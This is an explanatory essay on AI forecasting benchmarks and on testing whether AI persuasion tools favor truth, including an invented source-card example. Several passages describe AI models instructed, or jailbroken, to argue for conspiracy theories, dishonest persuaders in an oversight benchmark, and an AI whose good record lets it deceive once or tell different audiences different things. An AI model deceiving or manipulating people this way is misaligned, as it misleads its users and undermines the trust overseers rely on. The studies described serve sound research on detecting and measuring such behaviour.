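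In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI (*p* = 0.41), followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (*p* between 0.14 and 0.16). These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't establish it. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these a better test of judgment, since AI has an advantage on questions that reward looking up large amounts of data.

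However, the human forecasts were two years old. Thirty-nine superforecasters had answered once, in July 2024. By August 2026, events had settled 57 of their market questions and 521 of their database questions. The AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute acknowledged that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

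Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do better in teams that discuss and revise. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the objection is reasonable, since testing one person's single attempt may underestimate the accuracy a client would get.

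### How much comes from the market price

On market questions, ForecastBench gave both people and AI systems a strong hint, the market's own forecast from ten days before theirs was due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, calculated what a forecaster would score by repeating that forecast. It used the *Brier Index*, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score), adjusted for difficulty. Perfect foresight scores 100, and always saying 50% scores 50.

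| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own basic AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than they would have by repeating the market price. When given the price, the basic models made forecasts that were less accurate than the price itself. Without it, they were barely better than always forecasting 50%. They lacked the search tools and other help that companies such as Cassi give their systems, so their results may not apply to the best AI.

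Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Before the correction, Cassi's system (*p* = 0.004) and the superforecasters (*p* = 0.017) were significantly better. The comparison favors the market, because its price was ten days newer than the one the forecasters had seen.

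Most AI forecasters, then, add little for someone who can look up a market price. Good Judgment similarly cites a Financial Times test on US interest rates in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment also says its superforecasters were 100% sure of a rate cut in September 2025, when market prices implied a probability in the low 90s, and were right. But one success is weak evidence. Saying 100% instead of 92% improved their Brier score by only 0.006, and would have worsened it by 0.15 if rates had not been cut.

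### Tournaments on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a more recent comparison, in which people and current AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten of the site's Pro Forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones could not affect the choice. It combined the ten bots' forecasts into one and did the same with the Pros' forecasts, which it hid from the bots.

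Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the Pros in each tournament. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Was the Pros' lead significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
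| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bots almost closed the gap in less than a year. With only 99 shared questions in the spring, the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so either team could have been better. The Pros were ahead on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by more on many of the others. Individual Pros also kept an advantage longer than the averages suggest. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer.

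Adding more bots did not help. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Averaging cancels mistakes only when forecasters make different ones and are similarly skilled, and most of these bots were much weaker than the top ten.

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is open to everyone, and hundreds of entrants forecast events such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Other AI systems came second and fifth. In the previous Cup, people had taken the top two places. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told reporters he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

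A Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), so the winner among hundreds of entrants was probably lucky as well as good. It is harder to explain by luck how three AI systems finished in the top five, although systems built on similar models can be lucky together. The human entrants were also not necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

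Rankings in an open contest also depend on which entrants are counted. One of Metaculus's own bots finished 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3% of 1,130 people. But *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that it was in the bottom half among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

### What AI forecasts do for people

An accurate forecast helps only if people use it well. In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported that AI assistants made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had built the assistant to be overconfident. This suggests that part of the benefit came from something other than well-judged probabilities, such as facts or considerations people had missed. Models then were far worse at forecasting than today's.

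ForecastBench offers some newer evidence of how skilled people use a forecast they are given. The superforecasters could see the market price, and some explained that they agreed with it or had moved toward it. On the 57 market questions that events have settled, their Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market on the day their forecasts were due. They evidently departed from the price at the right times, which most AI entries did not. But no group of superforecasters worked without the price, so the comparison doesn't show how much it helped them. A market price also comes without the persuasive explanation that an AI would add.

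Leading forecasters now use AI routinely. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told reporters that he treats its system as another professional whose forecasts improve his own. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes speed as the main advantage, since an AI can do a week of research in half an hour. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. These accounts come from people who work with the companies, not from trials.

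AI may change the price of forecasts more than their accuracy. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. People who couldn't have afforded a forecast before can therefore get one, including people who want a number to support what they already believe.

### Questions that events never settle

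Forecasts can be scored only when their questions resolve. No event will show whether a war was justified, and a forecast about 2070 can't be scored in time to help anyone choose whom to trust today. In 2022, a forecasting tournament on long-term dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics drew 169 participants. Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score them on only 38 near-term questions. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on those, so the scores don't show which group's long-term forecasts to believe.

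One way to test long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes is to train a capable AI only on old data, then ask it about events that were decades away at the time but are now known. Finnveden suggested this in his essay for Forethought. The test would work only if the training data contained nothing about the later events.

Disputes about policy are harder because they concern cause and effect. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) gives the example of asking whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes only because an already bad economy helps the opposition win. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being bad in 2026, and the Democrats win 70% of the time if it is bad and 40% of the time if it isn't. Suppose also that, whoever wins, the economy is bad in 2027 60% of the time after a bad year and 20%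 of the time after a good one. The chance of a bad economy in 2027 is then 45% after a Democratic win and 33% after a Republican one, even though the winner has no effect on the economy.

A campaigner could quote both figures as evidence that Democrats harm the economy, and the forecasts would still prove accurate. To find out whether they do, a forecaster has to compare cases in which the economy started out the same. AI could do this for many background conditions at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to compare. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the other party had won, so the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position and change one thing. About a year before the essay, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions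 than on ordinary ones.

### Choosing which forecasts to ask for and quote

Even if every forecast is honest, a user can quote only the convenient ones. Suppose someone asks five AI forecasters the same question and their answers scatter around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the five will be about 62% and the lowest about 38%. Each side in a dispute can then cite a forecaster with an excellent record, and a reader who sees only that forecast will shift about 12 points in the direction the user prefers. Misleading people with true statements in this way, known as paltering, works equally well for true and false claims.

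Success stories about forecasters can mislead in the same way. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. Some of that return may well be skill, but newspapers do not report on the accounts that used similar methods and lost money.

Publishing every forecast before the event, with a date, the exact question and the rule for settling it, guards against selective quotation. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) comes close. It lists probabilities from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of experts and the Metaculus community, gives the AI systems' reasons, and records which questions have since resolved. Readers can see whether a quoted figure was typical or the most extreme of the group. But commercial forecasts often stay private. Hedge funds are among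 the quickest buyers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), and they have no reason to share the forecasts with rivals.

A forecaster who publishes every forecast can still choose easy questions. A calibrated forecaster who predicts only events that are 95% certain has an expected Brier score of 0.05, while the best possible forecaster of coin tosses scores 0.25. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. Changes in difficulty can also distort a record over time. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the newer questions in the pool were harder. Their forecasts and their accuracy relative to the market had not changed.

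Forecasters should therefore be compared on the same questions, which someone else should choose. In a political dispute, each side could write half of the questions. This would also limit the effect of slanted questions, because if one side asked only about a policy's drawbacks, the other could ask about its benefits.

### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast can cause or prevent the event it predicts. If a respected AI gives a bank a 60% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it gives a dam an 80% chance of bursting, engineers may repair the dam in time. The dam forecast would then get a very bad Brier score, 0.64, even though it helped prevent the burst.

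The forecaster can make the forecast conditional, such as by giving the chance that the dam bursts if nobody repairs it, and organizers can leave the question unscored if somebody does. That protects the forecaster's record but removes the evidence of whether the warning was right. The forecaster can also give the forecast to a third party, who reveals it only after the event. Nobody can act on the forecast before then, so this method gives a clean test of accuracy but suits trials of a forecaster better than public warnings.

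### Borrowing credit from a good record

A good record can also make a later falsehood more convincing. Suppose an AI has an average Brier score of 0.10 over 100 questions. It then gives a forecast of 95% for an event when its actual estimate is 5%. The expected score for that forecast is a very poor 0.86, but it raises the average over all 101 questions only to about 0.11. A developer or operator could therefore deliberately mislead people once, on something important, with almost no effect on the AI's average score. Feedback doesn't protect people from this, since Jones and colleagues found that it made them easier for a previously accurate AI to deceive.

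An honest forecaster's good record may also fail to carry over to a new subject. Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, during the year. Some experts see the repeated errors as a single mistake that affected many related questions. Others think the usual method of starting from historical rates works badly in this field.

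Publishing scores by subject would reveal such weaknesses, and giving important questions more weight would make a single lie about one of them lower the score more. Neither measure protects people before the first important lie is discovered. To catch problems earlier, Finnveden suggested that independent evaluators check whether an AI contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences. If the same system gives a merger a 30% chance of succeeding when a journalist asks and 80% when a shareholder does, evaluators can catch the inconsistency before the merger's outcome is known.

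## How to test a tool's balance before building it

A builder can estimate whether a tool favors truth before writing most of its software. This takes a rough prototype, a set of claims that experts have already settled, and participants who mostly don't know the answers. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write down which claims people will use the tool for, who will use it, and how someone could misuse it.
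2. Check the design against the four theoretical conditions for a truth advantage.
3. Build a cheap prototype, and randomly assign people to the tool arguing for the truth, the tool arguing for falsehood, or no tool.
4. Repeat the test with users who want to win and can choose what to show.
5. Calculate *a*, *b* and the break-even share, with confidence intervals.
6. Compare the break-even share with the share of use likely to be on the true side.
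7. Decide in advance which result would stop the project, and retest with stronger models.

The builder must write the stopping rule before collecting any data, although it uses quantities from the later steps.

*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, outlines five tools that AI might soon make possible. One of them, provenance tracing, makes a good example. It would split a document into single claims, follow each claim back to the original evidence, and rate the sources along the way. It would also look for groups of sources that only cite one another. The other four tools are notes on misleading text anywhere on the web, highlights on manipulative rhetoric, track records for public figures, and tests of how honest AI systems are.

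Forethought expects that getting people to use good tools, and to trust them only as much as they deserve, will be harder than paying for the tools. It estimates that an AI could write a note on a social media post for between 1 and 10 cents, which is very little if thousands of people read the post.

### Claims, users and misuse

Suppose a small company wants to build a tool that makes *source cards* for health claims. Before posting a claim, a writer types it into the tool, which finds the original study, quotes the relevant passage and explains in three sentences how the passage supports the claim. The writer then attaches this card to the post. All the figures for this tool are invented.

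The company expects doctors, journalists and people who share health news to use the card. The people most likely to misuse it are supplement sellers, who could use it to make one weak study look like proof.

The company must also decide what to measure, because the choice can change the result. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, a revision of their paper on conspiracy theories, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) added a fourth experiment with 1,272 people and four newer AI models. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after talking with the AI, and said how likely they would be to share it.

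Three of the four models moved beliefs strongly in both directions. But when the AI argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for a theory, no model raised that share by more than 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. So a tool can move beliefs almost equally in both directions and still favor truth in what people pass on. However, the study measured only what people said they would post.

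The company chooses belief as its main measure, because a reader can act on a false health claim without sharing it.

### Screening the design

Designers can find weaknesses in a tool before running an experiment by checking it against the four conditions for a truth advantage. False claims must be easy to expose, an opponent must have access to the same evidence, the judge must be able to grade individual steps, and someone must find out which verdicts were right.

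The source card lets readers catch a misquotation easily by comparing the claim with the quoted passage. It does not help when the study is wrong or later studies contradict it, because readers would have to search the literature to find out. The writer alone decides what the card shows, so there is no opponent. Many readers also won't realize how little they can conclude about people from a study of 12 mice. Nobody learns which cards were misleading unless the company checks a sample of them.

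Based on the screening, the card will probably work against misquotation but not against paltering (misleading people with true statements). To address this, the company could make each card also show the best source against the claim. This would roughly double the cost of a card, so the company first tests whether it needs the opposing source.

### A randomized test

Employees can make the prototype without building working software, by writing the cards with an ordinary chatbot and adding them to pictures of posts. The company chooses 40 claims that systematic reviews of the evidence have settled, half of them true and half false. Participants rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100, see a card and rate the claim again.

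People in the truth group see cards supporting true claims and cards opposing false ones. People in the falsehood group see the reverse. The no-tool group rates the same claims twice without seeing cards, which shows how much ratings change when people just think about a claim again.

Costello and colleagues left out a no-tool group because earlier studies with the same set-up had found almost no change in people who talked with the AI about something else. A new kind of tool has no earlier studies to rely on, so its builder should include a no-tool group.

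The builder should also check whether the AI argued for the side it was assigned. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, compared with 88–97% for the other three models. Refusals give truth a real advantage if they come with the tool and users can't get around them, so the main analysis should include every participant. A separate analysis of only the conversations where the AI complied shows what would happen if someone found a way to stop it refusing.

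Experimenters who mislead participants must correct the false beliefs afterwards. In the fourth experiment, a corrective conversation with a second AI did not undo the effect of accurate arguments, so a builder can safely give the correction to everyone.

### How many participants

To compare two equal groups, a test needs about this many people in each:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting and *σ* is the standard deviation of people's changes in belief. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *δ* if it exists. With *δ* = 5 points and *σ* = 20 points, *n* is 2 × 7.84 × 400 / 25, or about 250 people per group. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people.

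A standard deviation of 20 is realistic. The confidence intervals in the first three conspiracy experiments imply values between about 16 and 24.

Groups of 250 people are enough to compare the truth group with the falsehood group directly. If the builder also wants to correct for changes in the no-tool group, three equal groups need about 750 people each. The correction moves *a* and *b* in opposite directions, so any error in measuring the no-tool group's changes counts twice in the truth advantage.

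Asking each person about several claims is cheaper, but five answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of five people. With only 40 claims, a few unusual ones can affect the result, so the analysis should allow for differences between claims as well as between people.

### Users who want to win

In the test so far, the tool chose which study to show. But a supplement seller would try several wordings and keep the most convincing card. The company therefore hires people to use the tool, lets them run it as often as they like, and pays them for each reader they persuade. It offers the same terms to people arguing for the truth and people arguing for falsehood, because otherwise the comparison would partly measure who tried harder.

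An AI could also play the motivated user. Davidson (2023), in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, proposed using AI to find out which methods of persuasion favor truth. An earlier draft, *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), describes the method. A persuader AI practices convincing people of equal numbers of true and false claims. An analyzer AI then looks for techniques that appear more often in the arguments for false claims, and a detector AI learns to point these out to readers. The persuader practices again on readers who have this help, and the cycle repeats until the analyzer finds no new techniques. Developers would repeat the process for each new generation of AI.

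Suppose a technique is three times as common in arguments for false claims as in arguments for true ones. A reader who thought a claim had a 50% chance of being true should lower that estimate to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, after the detector reports the technique. The persuader then has a reason to avoid the technique and prefer ones that work better for true claims.

The draft also lists weaknesses. The detector can't catch an AI that misleads people by leaving things out, which is the main danger with the source card. The research could also do harm if someone leaked a powerful technique before people had defenses against it. A builder who finds such a technique can publish *a* and *b* without explaining how it works.

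Davidson's method is for finding good ways of arguing, while the seven steps are for measuring one tool. Lukas Finnveden recommended the method in his 2024 essay for Forethought for finding out which procedures and arguments lead people to the truth. He added that what works in technical subjects may not work in political ones, where questions are vaguer and people are more biased.

### Break-even shares from published data

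The conspiracy experiments provide real data for step 5. As before, *a* is the fall in belief when the AI argued against a theory, and *b* is the rise when it argued for one. The revised GPT-4o figures differ slightly from those in the January version. The intervals for the break-even shares are approximate and follow from the paper's intervals for *a* and *b*.

| Model | *a* | *b* | Break-even share | 95% interval |
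|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, jailbroken | 12.1 | 13.6 | 53% | 48–58% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 12.9 | 11.9 | 48% | 43–53% |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 11.0 | 4.6 | 29% | 19–40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | 58% | 51–65% |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 53% | 46–60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 39% | 30–48% |

For standard GPT-4o, the intervals with and without the accuracy instruction don't overlap. A builder could learn something this useful by adding one paragraph to a prototype's instructions.

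GPT-5.2 is not in the table because it has no break-even share. Belief fell by 14 points even when the model had instructions to promote the theory, so *b* is −14. When *b* is negative and *a* is positive, the average effect is good whatever people use the tool for.

The next table gives the invented results for the source card, with 750 people in each group. The group columns show how far average belief moved toward the truth.

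| Test | Truth group | Falsehood group | No tool | *a* | *b* | Break-even share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool chooses the source | +9 | −3 | +1 | 8 | 4 | 33% (18–48%) |
| A motivated user chooses | +10 | −8 | +1 | 9 | 9 | 50% (40–60%) |
| A motivated user chooses, and the card adds an opposing source | +9 | −2 | +1 | 8 | 3 | 27% (11–44%) |

The card appears to favor truth in the first test, but this advantage disappears when motivated users choose the source. Choosing the source helps them only a little when they argue for the truth, because the tool already finds good evidence for true claims, but much more when they argue for a falsehood. Adding an opposing source restores truth's advantage, as the screening suggested it might.

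The intervals are wide even with 2,250 participants per test because the break-even share is a ratio, which is hard to measure precisely when *a* and *b* are small. A test with 50 people per group would provide almost no information about this share.

### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed a related measure for procedures in which a weaker judge supervises a stronger AI. Their *agent score difference* is:

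log *p*ₜ − log *p*ᶠ

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the AI argues for it, and *p*ᶠ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the AI argues for that one instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A positive difference means that an AI rewarded for convincing the judge does better by arguing for the true answer.

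Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer measuring the agent score difference to measuring the judge's accuracy, and give an example in which accuracy is misleading: the AI may choose its own answer, and the judge always believes it. In their trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to grade-school math problems more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate while providing no supervision. The agent score difference would be zero, because the judge would believe a lie as readily as the truth.

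Unlike the truth advantage, the agent score difference includes what the judge already knew. A judge who ignores the AI and always gives the true answer an 80% probability still produces a difference of log 0.8 − log 0.2, or 1.39. The builder has to subtract the score of a judge working alone to see what the tool adds.

The paper's experiment makes this possible. It used 100 grade-school math problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and several models from 2024 as the persuaders. To avoid infinite values, it based its measure on the Brier score. By the paper's formula, this version of the measure equals 2 × (*p*ₜ − *p*ᶠ), so the truth advantage is half the gap between a procedure's score and the unaided judge's score.

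| Procedure | Agent score difference | Truth advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | – |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 0 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | −48 to −43 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | +7 to +9 |

The figure is so negative partly because the judge alone already gave the right answer an average probability of about 81%, which left wrong arguments more room to lower it than right arguments had to raise it. But the judge did much worse when it could question the AI than when it read a single argument. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the conversation itself made the judge easier to manipulate, which would mean that an interactive tool is not necessarily safer.

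The experiment was small, and its persuaders were following instructions to play a dishonest AI. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst results as well as the average in future tests. For the source card, the company should list the claims on which *b* was largest, because a card that works well for 39 claims could still lead people to take a dangerous dose of a drug.

### Estimating the mix of use

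A builder doesn't need to know exactly what *q*, the share of use on the true side, will be before the tool exists. With a break-even share of 27%, the builder only has to judge whether *q* will be above 27%, which is much easier than estimating *q* itself. With a break-even share of 50%, the same uncertainty about *q* could leave the builder unable to tell whether the tool will do good or harm.

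The company should count views, since a card affects beliefs only when someone reads it. Suppose 70% of cards support true claims, but cards for false claims get twice as many views each. Then *q* is 0.7 / (0.7 + 2 × 0.3), or 54%.

The company can estimate *q* roughly from similar products. When users asked Grok to check posts, it judged about half of them true. But people who want to check a post differ from people who want to promote one, so the company assumes a wide range for *q*, from 50% to 80%.

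| Card | Break-even share | Net effect at *q* = 0.5 | Net effect at *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's source only | 50% | 0 | +5.4 |
| With an opposing source | 27% | +2.5 | +5.8 |

The card with an opposing source is better at both ends of the range. It has less total persuasive power (*a* + *b* is 11 instead of 18), but more of that power favors the truth.

After a limited release, the company can measure *q* directly. If it checks 200 random card views each month, the margin of error will be about 7 percentage points. The company should keep checking, because sellers may take months to discover the tool.

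### The stopping rule

The company decides in advance to build the card only if, in the test with motivated users, the whole 95% interval for the break-even share is below 50%. It uses 50% because that is the lowest value of *q* it considers plausible. The original card fails because its interval reaches 60%, but the card with an opposing source passes because its interval ends at 44%.

Without a rule like this, a company that has already spent money on a tool can easily justify continuing by choosing the more favorable test or the outcome that looks best. Costello and colleagues registered their main analyses in advance for three of their four experiments. They did not separately register the experiment with the accuracy instruction, so they call all its results exploratory.

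Retesting after each redesign weakens the rule, because every test is another chance to pass by luck. A card with a true break-even share of exactly 50% has about a 2.5% chance of passing any one test, but about a 12% chance of passing at least one of five. The company should therefore test the final design again, with new participants and new claims.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests that organizations with fewer resources but better incentives could focus on evaluating tools publicly, which may cost less than building them. Such a group could hold the company to its rule. The essay also gives a reason to test before release. People may keep relying on an early tool even when better ones exist, especially if it recommends itself over its rivals.

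### When the product changes

A prototype differs from the finished product, and the product will change too. Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro while Costello and colleagues were collecting data for their fourth experiment. Claude, Grok and Gemini had the same instructions in that experiment, but their break-even shares ranged from 39% to 58%. A company that switches models has in effect built a different tool and should test it again.

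Retesting also shows whether the stakes have risen. *a* + *b* was about 25 points for standard GPT-4o and about 40 for the three newer models. Some of this increase may come from longer conversations or different participants. But if the break-even share stays the same, a 60% increase in *a* + *b* also increases the damage from a bad mix of use by 60%.

A builder with results from several models can look for a trend. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared the agent score difference with how persuasive each AI was. In debates, the difference favored truth-telling more when the AI was more persuasive, while consultancy showed no clear pattern. They tested only five versions of the persuader, so the trend is weak evidence about much stronger models.

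The tool's real users may also differ from the test's participants. Across all four experiments by Costello and colleagues, the estimated value of *a* + *b* was 17.5 points for the quarter of people who were hardest to move and 39.1 for the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions, but frequent users of AI were harder. If a tool mainly attracts people who trust AI, a test on the general public may underestimate its power.

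A prototype test is better at comparing two designs than at predicting the exact effect of either. If an opposing source reduces *b* by two thirds in the prototype, it will probably also reduce *b* in the product, even if every shift is smaller outside the laboratory. A staged release lets the company repeat the comparison with real users before the tool reaches everyone.

### Questions without known answers

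The test works only on claims whose truth the experimenters know, but people most need help with questions that nobody has settled. In a comment on Davidson's post, Wei Dai asked whether the method would work for philosophy, which has no list of statements that everyone can be very sure are true or false.

A question can be hard for participants even when the experimenters know the answer. One way to find such questions, suggested in the 2022 draft, is to pick AI statements at random from those another AI has disputed, then investigate them until experts are highly confident of the truth. This is expensive, but it produces test questions as difficult and important as the ones the tool will be used on.

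Finnveden argued in another essay for Forethought that people could find methods that work on questions with known answers, then apply them to questions that even experts can't settle. If a certain kind of argument misleads people about chemistry and history, they have some reason to distrust it in ethics.

That reasoning is weakest for the subjects that are hardest to check. *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that a powerful tool could lead people away from the truth without anyone noticing, because nobody can measure the error. Forethought is most worried about conceptual research, where people are poor at telling a correct explanation from a merely satisfying one, and least worried about forecasting, where predictions can be checked against events.

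A builder can partly test whether results carry over by sorting the claims by difficulty. Suppose the break-even share is 20% for claims that a reader could check in a minute, 30% for those that take an hour, and 45% for those that took experts several weeks. The tool passes on every group, but it could fail on questions that experts have not yet settled, because the share rises with difficulty. If the share stays near 25% at every level, the builder has more reason to expect the advantage to continue.
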